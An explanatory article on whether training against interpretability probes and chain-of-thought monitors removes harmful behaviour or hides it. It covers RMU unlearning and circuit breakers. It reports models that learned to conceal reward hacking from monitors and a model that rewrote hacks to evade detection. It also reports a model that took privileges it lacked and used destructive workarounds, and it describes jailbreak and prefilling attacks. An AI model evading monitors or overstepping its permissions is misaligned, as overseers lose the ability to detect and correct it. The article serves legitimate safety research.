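# Removing a Capability or Hiding It: The Dispute over Training on a Model's Internals

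## What it means to train on a model's internals

Training on a model's internals means using the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its answer, and not only the answer, to decide how training changes the network. Most training uses only the outputs. Engineers compare what a model writes with a target text, or have a person or a program score it, and adjust the model to improve its next attempt. Researchers have started using internals as well because some faults, especially deception, may not show in the text. But safety researchers hope to audit finished models with the same tools that find these faults, and training against a tool may leave the fault in place and make the tool unable to detect it. People disagree about whether this happens and whether some methods avoid it, and all sides use words like "removed" and "hidden" loosely.

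### Activations, layers and probes

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while it runs, but the network computes its activations afresh for every input. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token starts as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe how information passes between layers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer takes its input from a running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its result back in. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer deletes it. The stream has hundreds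 of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

The residual stream has no preferred coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. So a model's behavior doesn't determine which direction represents a property like "this text is toxic". A detector tuned to one direction could fail completely on the rotated copy, even though both models produce the same text.

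A probe is a small classifier that reads one property, such as deception, from activations. To build one, researchers run labeled texts through the model, record the activations at some layer, and fit the classifier to the labels. The simplest kind is linear. In the notation of Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a text of n tokens with activation vectors x₁ … xₙ gets the score

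f = (1/n) · Σ w·xⱼ

where w is a list of learned weights, in effect a direction in activation space. A standard function turns the score into a probability, and the probe fires when the probability passes a threshold. Probes cost very little to run, because the model has already computed the activations. Kramár and colleagues built theirs to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google now runs such probes on Gemini, its main model. They also found that probes fitted on short texts did badly on long ones. A silent probe can be wrong, then, even when nobody has trained a model against it.

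Probes are only the most common case. Steven Byrnes, in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), counts anything that takes in activations and outputs one or more numbers as an interpretability system. This includes even a team of people who study a frozen model for a week and then rate it for scheming from 0 to 10. The dispute is about how the number is then used.

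### Loss, reward, and checking afterwards

It can go into the loss. A loss is a number that training drives down, and since every step from the weights to the loss is a differentiable formula, calculus gives the direction in which to nudge each weight. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, did this with a small Google model, Gemma-3-1B, and a probe for toxic text. Their loss was

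L_total = L_LM + λ · p_probe(h)

Here L_LM is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, h is the average activation at layer 20, p_probe is the probability of toxicity the probe assigns to h, and λ sets how much the probe counts. The probe stays frozen while the gradient passes through it into the model. For a linear probe, the derivative of p_probe with respect to h is p_probe(1 − p_probe)·w, where w is the probe's direction. The most direct way to lower the probe penalty is therefore to push h backwards along w, which works whether or not the text becomes less toxic.

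In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model samples an answer, something scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm doesn't differentiate through whatever produced the score, so w never appears in the update. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probe scores this way to reduce hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. When one probe flagged a claim, they asked the model to maintain, retract or correct it, and further probes graded its retractions and corrections. The grading probes ran on the activations of the original, frozen model as it processed the new text, so the model in training could raise its score by writing something else, but not by changing its activations alone.

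Wehner and Fritz also tried an even less direct method, in which the probe is used only to rank texts. They sampled five answers to each prompt, labeled the one with the lowest probe score "chosen" and the one with the highest "rejected," and trained the model to prefer the chosen one. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, distinguishes using a probe in the loss from using it in the reward. He says he does not know how much harder a probe is to break when no gradient passes through it.

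Some methods that fit Nanda's list use no detector. Circuit breakers disrupt the activations a model computes on harmful content, while latent adversarial training perturbs activations during training and teaches the model to behave safely despite the perturbations. Both act on the model's internals without rewarding it for a low probe score.

All of this changes the model's weights, but developers can also use interpretability tools to check a model without changing them. Google does this with its probes on Gemini. A flagged request can trigger a safeguard, but the model isn't trained on the result. Nanda describes the hope of keeping interpretability as a "test set," like exam questions that no student has seen. Wehner and Fritz used probes for both training and checking. They trained against some probes, kept two others out of training, and fitted two fresh ones on the model's new activations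 after training ended. The kept-out probes show whether the property can still be read where it used to be, while the fresh ones show whether probes of that kind can read it anywhere at that layer.

### Removal, suppression and concealment

A model can learn a dangerous procedure, such as how to make a nerve agent, from its training text. If its developers train it further and their tests then no longer detect that knowledge, this could have happened in three quite different ways.

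Removal means that the model no longer has the capability. The natural measure is the effort needed to restore it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses this measure, counting a capability as fully removed when restoring it takes about as much effort as creating it in a model that never had it. Under suppression, the steps are still in the weights, but something learned on top stops them from reaching the output. Teaching a model to refuse has this effect, and according to the same document, anyone with access to the weights can undo such safeguards with a little further training. Under concealment, the monitor fails. The model still writes out the steps, but the probe that used to fire on such answers no longer does. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because gradient descent only has to shift some activations away from w.

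| | Does the model write the steps when asked? | Does the old probe fire on its answers? | Are the steps still in the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | No | No | No |
| Suppression | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Concealment | Yes | No | Yes |

Here, reading the outputs reveals concealment, because anyone can recognize the steps on the page. This may not work for deception, since a good lie looks like a true statement, and then a negative result from the probe is nearly all the evidence there is. Telling removal from suppression requires a method other than reading the outputs or using the old probe.

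Research on machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget chosen data, uses similar terms but defines them slightly differently. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) reserves "removal" for eliminating the influence of particular training data on the parameters and "suppression" for controlling outputs. It attributes confusion about whether unlearning can satisfy the law to the habit of using the two terms interchangeably. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, adds that suppression can act on the input, the activations, or the output. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) put a middle level between the two, where the knowledge is weaker inside the network but partly recoverable. Their top level, "true forgetting," is stricter than the cost standard because it requires a model equivalent to one trained from scratch without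 the data. As the middle level suggests, the cost standard also allows for degrees, so a method can partly remove a capability.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

"Removed" is a good word for the nerve-agent procedure but a poor one for lying, because the procedure is a capability (something the model can do) and lying is mostly a propensity (something it tends to do). *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference mathematically. In its mathematical model, more of a capability always raises the chance of success at a task, while a propensity has an ideal band, and too little or too much of it hurts performance. For example, a reckless system and a timid one both choose badly between a safe ten dollars and riskier, larger sums. A propensity is a position on a scale, so training can move it, but no position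 on the scale amounts to having no propensity.

A model that has stopped lying still has the ability to lie, which takes little more than the skills it uses to write a con man's dialogue for a novel and to tell true sentences from false ones. Removing the ability would remove those skills too. Developers want a model that reliably does not lie, even when nobody is watching. The difference between ability and behavior also affects how to interpret retraining results. If a model trained to forget how to make a nerve agent recovers the steps after a few minutes of retraining on other material, it probably never lost them. But an honest model that starts lying after a few minutes of training on lies gives very little evidence about whether its honesty was real.

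Nobody observes a capability directly. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, having the capability, from performance, showing it. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if the right prompt or a push on the activations is enough to bring it out, and absent if that takes training. Suppression leaves the procedure latent, whereas removal would make it absent. A test that simply asks the model for the steps measures its propensity to use the information it has, as Deeb and Roger (2024) observe in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*

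### Present or absent to whom?

Deeb and Roger also offer a strict definition of removal. It applies to a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If Y is the answer, θ the trained weights, and U the unlearning process, the information is gone if and only if I(U(θ), Y) = 0. Here I is Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much knowing one quantity helps predict another. This means that if the true answer had been 1949, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different.

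The definition is clean, but it puts no limit on the reader. Shannon's measure credits whoever examines the weights with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with intercepted messages in code. By Shannon's measure the messages are full of information about the enemy's plans, since infinite computation would crack them. To an officer without the key they are noise. Their remedy is to name the reader. Let V be the set of prediction methods that an observer can use. Then the usable information, or V-information, that X carries about Y is

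I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise (measured by the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer) that any method in V can reach without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it can reach after seeing X. The difference is how much X helps an observer limited to the methods in V. If V contains every possible function, the difference equals Shannon's measure.

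Two probes can extract different amounts of information from the same activations. Suppose two activations each take the value +1 or −1, all four combinations are equally common, and a property holds exactly when the signs agree. A linear probe can only weight the two numbers and add them, so its best prediction is always 50% and its usable information is zero. A probe that multiplies the two numbers is right every time and gets one full bit. So even if training reduces the usable information to zero for every linear probe, a stronger probe may still be able to recover the property.

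Computation can also create usable information, as decoding a message does, even though processing data can never add information by Shannon's measure. Much of what a network's layers do is convert properties that are hard to extract from the raw text into ones a simple probe can detect. Further training can reverse this, making those properties hard for the probe to detect.

Where the observer looks also matters. Deeb and Roger point to RMU, an unlearning method that disturbs a model's activations on dangerous text. Probes on RMU models do poorly, yet jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, still bring out the knowledge. The knowledge was gone from the activations that the probes examined but remained in the weights. A relearning test, which trains the model briefly to see how fast a capability returns, amounts to a stronger observer, one who can change the weights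 as well as read them. If an attack recovers the facts, the model still had them. If it fails, the facts are probably gone, but the attack may have been too weak.

Researchers disagree about whether training on a model's internals removes the harmful computation or moves it to where available interpretability tools cannot find it. Some expect the computation to be hidden whenever an interpretability signal is used in training. Others hold that circuit breakers and similar methods are an exception because they do not reward the model for passing a detector. A third view is that the outcome depends on the details of the training, such as whether the model can score well without the unwanted behavior.

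## The case for keeping interpretability signals out of training

The best-known objection to training on interpretability signals comes from *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He argued that when developers optimize against a detector of "unaligned thoughts," they are optimizing partly for more aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. More generally, he wrote, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

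In neighboring items on the list, Yudkowsky explains why this worried him. He holds that behavior can't establish whether a capable system is safe, because a system that understands its situation can choose outputs that mislead the people watching it, so developers have to examine its internals. But developers who discover that a medium-strength model is planning to kill them don't learn from this how to build a stronger model that isn't. The obvious fix is to penalize the plan and keep training, and in the two sentences he warns about that step. He doesn't deny that the penalty does some good, but the detector stops flagging the plan whether the model has dropped it or hidden it, so developers can no longer use the detector to find out which happened.

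Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, turned the warning into a rule in March 2025 and called breaking it "the most forbidden technique." *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay that reviews the dispute and tentatively favors training on some such signals, quotes the rule at length. Developers may train on a model's output X, but never on the method M that produced it or the technique T they use to examine M. His reason is that developers use T to find out whether the model is misbehaving, and a model trained on T learns to defeat it, which leaves them blind "in exactly the ways you most need to know what is going on."

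Mowshowitz's rule covers more than Yudkowsky's warning does. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks tidy would break the rule even with no detector of bad thoughts involved. The rule exempts outputs, but the alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks it shouldn't. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, he objects even to training on human ratings of outputs, since this rewards bad behavior that looks good and leaves behind the problems that are hardest to notice. His position is consistent, but it would rule out most of the ways developers now train models to behave. Mowshowitz's rule is more practical because developers have to train on something, and it lets them train on outputs while keeping everything else for monitoring.

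### The experiment on written reasoning

Mowshowitz's post was prompted by an OpenAI experiment that Baker and colleagues described in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. The OpenAI team trained one such model on coding tasks where it could cheat, which researchers call reward hacking, for instance by making the tests pass without writing code that did the job. A monitor read the written reasoning for signs of cheating. When the team trained the model against this monitor, the model learned concealment in the sense defined above, and went on cheating without making that obvious in its reasoning.

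The monitor read text, however, and a probe reads activations, so the result doesn't automatically transfer to probes. The experiment still gives the prohibition some support, because the model learned to fool the monitor when training used only its score. As *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* points out, the training algorithm never differentiated through the monitor. Developers therefore can't assume that a probe is safe to train on because it enters through the reward, although passing a gradient through the probe would add more direct pressure.

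The same essay gives two reasons to think that training on written reasoning is worse than training on activations. First, if a plan to cheat disappears from the text and continues only in the activations, no monitor that reads the text can detect it, whereas if the plan moves away from the direction one probe reads, a new probe or one at another layer may still find it. Second, people read chains of thought but not raw activations, so a probe penalty doesn't damage anything human auditors were relying on. The second reason seems weaker, because a person reading a transcript may notice that the reasoning has become oddly evasive, but can't see that activations have drifted by looking at a few thousand numbers. On the whole, Baker and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that a penalty can teach evasion, but it is poor evidence about how often a probe penalty would do so.

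Later work on written reasoning has also complicated the rule. OpenAI's researchers proposed keeping reasoning honest by training only against monitors that see the output and not the reasoning, which is almost exactly Mowshowitz's advice. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that models trained this way can still produce reasoning that hides bad behavior. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may generalize and write safe-looking reasoning too. Also, because later words depend on earlier ones, innocent-looking reasoning can make a safe answer more likely, and training then reinforces both. The paper offers a mitigation for each effect.

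*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) supports the other side. It describes a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, in the sense of mutual information, and uses no labels or monitor. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, one of them through training against a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. The method trains on M, so Mowshowitz's rule forbids it, but Yudkowsky's warning hardly applies because the reward contains no detector of bad thoughts for the model to evade. Yudkowsky's version of the prohibition seems the better guide here. The method is not a complete remedy, though, because reasoning can predict an answer well and still leave out the motive for it.

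### Rejecting a model and penalizing it

Developers can get a model that passes a test by training on the test or by discarding every model that fails it. In a 2025 post discussed in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Matt MacDermott used arithmetic to argue that discarding the failures is better.

Suppose developers have a list of training ideas, 10% of which would produce an aligned model, meaning one whose actual goals match what its developers intend. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. Suppose too that the test is easy to get around, because a small change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails would produce a misaligned model that passes.

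| | Aligned | Misaligned | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Models that pass when failures are discarded | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Models that pass when training penalizes failure | 100 | 900 | 10% |

In the second row, the developers train a model, test it, and start again with another idea if it fails. They are drawing at random from the models that pass, so the 50% follows from Bayes' rule. In the third row, the penalty changes each failing model just enough to pass, which by assumption leaves its alignment unchanged. Every model then passes, so the developers learn nothing from the test. MacDermott calls this 10% an intuition, since nobody can say for certain how the penalty would change the path of training.

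He illustrates the difference with someone who wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker and tests people by asking them to translate a single phrase. The test works quite well on strangers stopped in the street, but it stops working if a poster announces the phrase and the prize, because anybody can then look up the translation.

Reaching 50% takes five or six complete training runs on average, because only 18% of models pass, and that would be very expensive for a leading model. The figure also depends heavily on the starting assumptions. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, discarding failures raises the aligned share to about 2%. Adding tests helps a lot if they fail independently of one another. With two such tests of the original quality, 81 aligned and 9 misaligned models pass both, which raises the aligned share to 90%.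 This is a reason to keep several measures out of training rather than just one.

Critics of the arithmetic point out that training ideas are unlikely to succeed or fail independently. Alignment may be easy, in which case most ideas work, or hard, in which case hardly any do. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. Developers who keep trying until something passes will always get a passing model, and it will be aligned 10% of the time, the same as if they had not used the test.

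Developers would do better to count how many models fail before one passes. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is still 50%. If two fail and the third passes, the chance is about 1%, because two failures in a row are strong evidence of being in the bad world. The test is still informative in that case, provided that the developers are willing to stop if the results are bad. Defenders of discarding failures concede that it only helps when some ideas work and others don't, but they reply that even if alignment is fairly easy, it would be surprising if everything worked.

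Real developers choose what to try next based on which earlier attempts scored well, which is a weak form of training on the test. In ordinary machine learning, this causes some overfitting, though much less than gradient descent on the same score. So the difference between checking and training is in practice one of degree, but it can be large.

### A measure that nobody has trained on

Defenders of the prohibition now argue mainly that developers have few ways to tell whether a model is misaligned, and that each provides the best evidence when it hasn't been used in training. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda argued that critics were too hard on such research. A commenter replied that the real worry was Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the hallucination work of Prasad and colleagues, which seemed to be planning to help leading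 AI companies train on internals for money, when "we need interpretability tools to be our held-out test set for alignment." Nanda said he would be surprised if that was the plan.

The argument is that once developers train a model on an interpretability tool's output, they can no longer tell whether the tool works, even if it still does. When a probe for dishonesty detects nothing in a model that wasn't trained against it, that is some evidence that the model is honest. That evidence is lost if the model was trained to keep the probe from detecting anything, because developers would then see the same result whether or not the model was honest.

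This form of the argument also allows for exceptions. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* concludes that any measure of alignment can in principle be used in training, as long as other measures uncorrelated with it are kept for checking. A reader commenting on it says the danger is training on every reliable method, which would leave none for checking. But it is hard to establish that two measures are uncorrelated. They may have the same blind spots, or both may become less reliable when training pushes on one of them, and developers might learn this only after they can no longer rely on either.

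*Don't You Mean the Most Conditionally Forbidden Technique?* proposes that companies training on interpretability signals run their safety evaluations on the model from before that training, and publish that version alongside the new one. Its author reasons that the new model deserves no more trust than the old. The proposal would preserve the evidence about the old model, but it wouldn't show what the later training did, which is what is in dispute.

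Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes how the company tries to limit the influence of its oversight on training. It treats its outer layer of oversight (monitoring during training, audits, and monitoring of deployed models) as a test set, which it neither trains on nor tunes against. When this layer reveals a problem, engineers recreate it in a small fixed evaluation, which they use to compare possible fixes. The data they then train on comes from a source separate from both. Anthropic admits that what its monitors find still influences training indirectly, and says that it looks for the root cause of a problem before trying to fix it. It has deliberately not tried to fix some problems, including unwanted whistleblowing by the model, because it hasn't analyzed their causes enough.

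### How the labs have kept the rule

Most of the record concerns written reasoning, where the rule became close to an industry norm. In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several organizations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which described the ability to monitor reasoning as promising but possibly fragile. They asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gave more specific advice in its own *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). It advised developers not to train reasoning to "look nice," all else equal, and declined to recommend that they publish raw reasoning, since that could create pressure to clean it up. But it allowed that process supervision, which scores a model's individual steps of reasoning, might improve safety enough to justify the damage to monitoring.

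OpenAI says that it aims to avoid "strong optimization pressure" applied directly to chains of thought, and that it will report how monitorable its new reasoning models are. Anthropic says in its report on Mythos Preview that it does not train against monitors that read chains of thought or internal activations, with two exceptions. Some of its training examples came from earlier models' transcripts that had passed through filters with access to the reasoning. A technical error also gave the code that computes rewards access to the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a task).

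The error occurred in tasks involving graphical computer use, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the final model's reasoning, but thinks it plausibly affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reviewed the history in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. It counted at least two independent technical errors. An earlier error had affected less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic apparently hadn't decided whether it wanted to avoid such training. Redwood guessed that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking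 all of them for this mistake.

Redwood Research also thought the larger error was easy to catch. If 8% of episodes are faulty, someone who inspects a hundred at random will miss the fault only about once in four thousand tries, though the same inspection would almost certainly have missed the smaller error. An automatic check could also change the reasoning, leave the rest of the episode as it was, and test whether the reward changes. Redwood estimated that a reasonably reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up. It added that Anthropic's safety case for the model did not rely heavily on written reasoning, so the lapse was not typical of how the company handles the things it relies on most.

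In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI then built a system to detect such training automatically, scanned its past runs, and found that it had made the same kind of mistake. While several recent models were being trained, a grader that helped set the reward could read their reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, this happened in 1.5% of episodes.

OpenAI looked for damage from the accidental grading and found none. The grader gave similar scores whether or not it saw the reasoning, and a general measure of monitorability stayed about constant through the affected stages. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the discovery would otherwise have raised about deploying the models. The evidence couldn't rule out a rare effect. Suppose a model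 mentions a wish for power in one out of every thousand affected episodes, and the grader marks it down only then. The model could learn to stop mentioning it without changing either of OpenAI's measurements. Redwood put the chance that the training had suppressed signs of this sort at perhaps 3%. Small-scale experiments offer limited reassurance because leading labs use so much reinforcement learning that even a tiny fraction of it may exceed the amount used in most published studies.

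These episodes are better evidence of how hard the rule is to keep than of what happens when a lab breaks it. They also suggest that accidental grading may not be the largest threat. Redwood Research thinks two other routes could easily matter more: new models learn from the transcripts of older ones and may inherit their habits, and training on outputs can also affect the reasoning. It warned activists and company staff against focusing too much on direct training against chains of thought.

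Written reasoning is becoming a weaker source of evidence. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, reported by Financial Express in *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, researchers asked models to alter their reasoning in specified ways. When the reasoning was of moderate length, GPT-5.5 Thinking managed this 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. At the highest reasoning settings, some of Astra's successful simulated attacks involved no written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes the trend to ordinary progress. Models that predict text better can do more without writing their reasoning down, and reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give them more control over what they write. OpenAI expects monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models scale.

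Leaving written reasoning out of the reward has thus not been enough to keep it informative, so leaving probes out may not be enough to keep them informative either. But the trend also makes the scarcity argument more pressing. OpenAI is now looking into activation monitoring as an alternative to relying on visible reasoning alone. If auditors are about to depend more on internals, making those readings harder to trust would do more harm than before.

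### What the argument assumes

The 10% in MacDermott's third row depends on his assumption that evasion is cheap. Relaxing it shows how much is at stake. Of the thousand models, the test catches 810 misaligned ones. Suppose the penalty makes a share h of these honest and teaches the rest to evade. Everything then passes, and the aligned share is

(100 + 810h) / 1000

When h is zero, this is the original 10%. It reaches 50%, the figure for discarding failures, when h is about 0.49. On these numbers, penalizing therefore beats discarding if more than about 49% of the caught models respond by changing what they do instead of how it looks. The developers would still have used up their test, and would need another one to measure h.

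A stress test in Anthropic's report gives some idea of how easily a monitor can be evaded. The company took transcripts of reward hacking that its training monitor reliably caught and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to be less detectable. With one attempt each, detection rates fell by between 1% and 60%, but no hack dropped below the threshold for a severe alert. When the model had up to ten rounds of five variants and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks dropped below that threshold. Anthropic calls the second setting unrealistically adversarial because it doesn't train against this monitor. That is a fair defense, but it holds only while the company keeps to that rule. The test shows that evasions could be found within fifty attempts. But it used a capable model that was deliberately searching for them and a monitor that read transcripts, so it doesn't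 show that gradient descent would find them or that probes are as easy to fool.

The other assumption is that the model has a continuing reason to misbehave. *Don't You Mean the Most Conditionally Forbidden Technique?* makes this explicit by comparing training to natural selection. Training for capability produces bad behaviors, and the interpretability penalty removes those the tool detects. As this cycle repeats, the surviving behaviors are those the tool misses. The comparison holds only if training keeps producing new bad behavior, which it does whenever misbehaving earns reward. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, a hack that got past the monitor still earned the reward for passing the tests.

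Training may stop producing covert misbehavior if honest work scores just as well. Anthropic tried to create this condition after early internal use of Mythos Preview revealed problems such as the model taking privileges it hadn't been given, using destructive workarounds and going beyond the scope of its task. The company added training tasks that penalized such behavior but didn't reward finishing the job, so that the model would gain nothing by doing the same things more covertly.

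## The case that defensive objectives differ in kind

Anthropic tried to discourage covert misbehavior in Mythos Preview by not rewarding the model for completing the task. Circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and the unlearning method RMU never reward harmful tasks. Their defensive objectives are meant to disrupt harmful computation or keep behavior safe under attack, and don't reward the model for passing a monitor. These methods use activations in training, so Mowshowitz's rule appears to forbid them. Their defenders think the reasons for the rule don't apply here, but whether they are right depends on the details of the loss functions.

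### RMU: sending hazardous text to one random point

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 3,668 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. It also introduces Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU).

RMU uses two copies of a model, one frozen and one in training. Both read the same text, and the loss looks at their activations at one chosen layer. On hazardous text the loss is

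L_forget = average over tokens of ‖h_new − c·u‖²

and on harmless text it is

L_retain = average over tokens of ‖h_new − h_old‖²

Here h_new is the activation vector that the model in training computes for a token, and h_old is the frozen copy's vector for the same token. The double bars mean the length of a vector, so both losses are squared distances. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction, which the researchers draw once and keep fixed, and c sets how far along u the target lies. The full loss is L_forget + α · L_retain, where α sets how much the harmless text counts.

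When the model is given a paper on how to reconstruct a virus, training pulls the activation for every token toward c·u, a point that has no meaning to the model and is the same for every hazardous passage. Training keeps the activations for a harmless encyclopedia article where they were. Li and colleagues found that when activations in an early layer are made very large, the later layers cannot process them. Training stops before the forget loss reaches zero, but if it did reach zero, all hazardous tokens would produce the same vector, and the later layers could not distinguish one dangerous text from another.

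RMU changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. The hazardous text came from biology papers and from documents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The researchers had collected harmless text on neighboring subjects, but RMU worked better with unrelated Wikipedia articles, because training on closely related text risked teaching the model the forgotten material again.

They applied RMU to biology and cybersecurity knowledge in three open models. Random guessing gets 25% on their questions. MMLU tests broad general knowledge, and MT-Bench tests conversational ability.

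| | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 8.30 → 8.17 |

Older unlearning methods did much worse. The one that removed the most biology knowledge left Zephyr at 43.8% and cut its MT-Bench score to 1.43, which means it could barely hold a conversation. Models trained with RMU also lost a good deal of ordinary knowledge of virology and computer security.

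Li and colleagues then tested whether the knowledge could still be read from the models' internals. They fitted linear probes to the unlearned models on half the questions and tested them on the other half. At every layer, the probes did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for adversarial prompts against Yi. The search jailbroke the original model in under 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned one after 2,500. It covered only one prompt from each subject.

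In discussing the probes, the paper says that RMU does not merely hide the information, but a few paragraphs later it concedes that a method which changes three layers "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it." The second description has held up better, since *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* and *Probing Knowledge Recovery in Unlearned Models* both report recovering part of the knowledge.

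RMU has nevertheless become a standard starting point for research on unlearning. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) treats it as the leading example of unlearning through activations, but criticizes it for disturbing activations indiscriminately. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that a single word from the hazardous material can make an RMU-trained model misbehave on a harmless question, much as a trigger word sets off a backdoor. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced the random target u with a direction associated with truthfulness, and the resulting models both forgot the hazardous material and scored higher on a test of truthful answers.

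### Circuit breakers: turning activations away from where they were

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, extended RMU from dangerous knowledge to harmful answers in general. Their main method, representation rerouting, dispenses with the random target. On harmful text the new activations may point anywhere, as long as they don't point where the old ones did:

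L_reroute = ReLU( cos(h_old, h_new) )

The cosine similarity, cos, is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the loss stops falling once the vectors are at right angles. Without ReLU, training would keep pushing the new vector toward the exact opposite of the old one, which carries as much information as the original.

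On harmless text the loss is again a distance, L_retain = ‖h_old − h_new‖. The two parts combine as

L = c_s · L_reroute + c_r · L_retain, with c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = α · t/2T

where t is the current training step, T is the total number of steps and α is a constant. For Llama-3-8B, Zou and colleagues set α to 10 and T to 150. The weight on rerouting therefore starts near 10 and the weight on retention near zero. By step 75 they are 7.5 and 2.5, and at the end both are 5. The schedule makes sense because the two models are identical at first. The retain loss is then zero, and it begins to matter only once rerouting has started to disturb harmless text.

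Llama 3 had already learned to refuse, so a harmful request would put it into a refusing state, and the activations that the researchers wanted to disrupt would not appear. For the harmful training text, they therefore often dropped the request and kept only a harmful answer written by an uncensored model. They also added examples of good refusals to the harmless text so that training would preserve them. The loss applied at layers 10 and 20, and training adjusted small add-on matrices in layers 0 to 20. The run took 20 minutes on one chip.

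*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* reports tests on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks that try to make models comply. With circuit breakers, average compliance across ten settings fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B. The most informative attack is prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer. Ordinary refusal training gave little protection once the answer had begun. Llama 3 complied 84.9% of the time with that training alone and 3.3% of the time with circuit breakers. A version of Mistral trained against one particular attack resisted that attack somewhat better than the circuit-breaker version (7.8% compliance against 11.2%), but its average compliance across all ten settings was 31.7%.

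The researchers also tested the method on models that use software tools. When Llama 3 was forced to begin its response with a function call, the method reduced its compliance with harmful requests from 82% to 14%. Protection was weaker for kinds of harm far from the training examples, so the method was not acting on a single mechanism behind all harmful behavior.

General ability hardly changed, and Llama 3's refusals of harmless requests from real users rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. Outside testers found a much larger rise, from 4% to 38.5%, on another set of harmless prompts.

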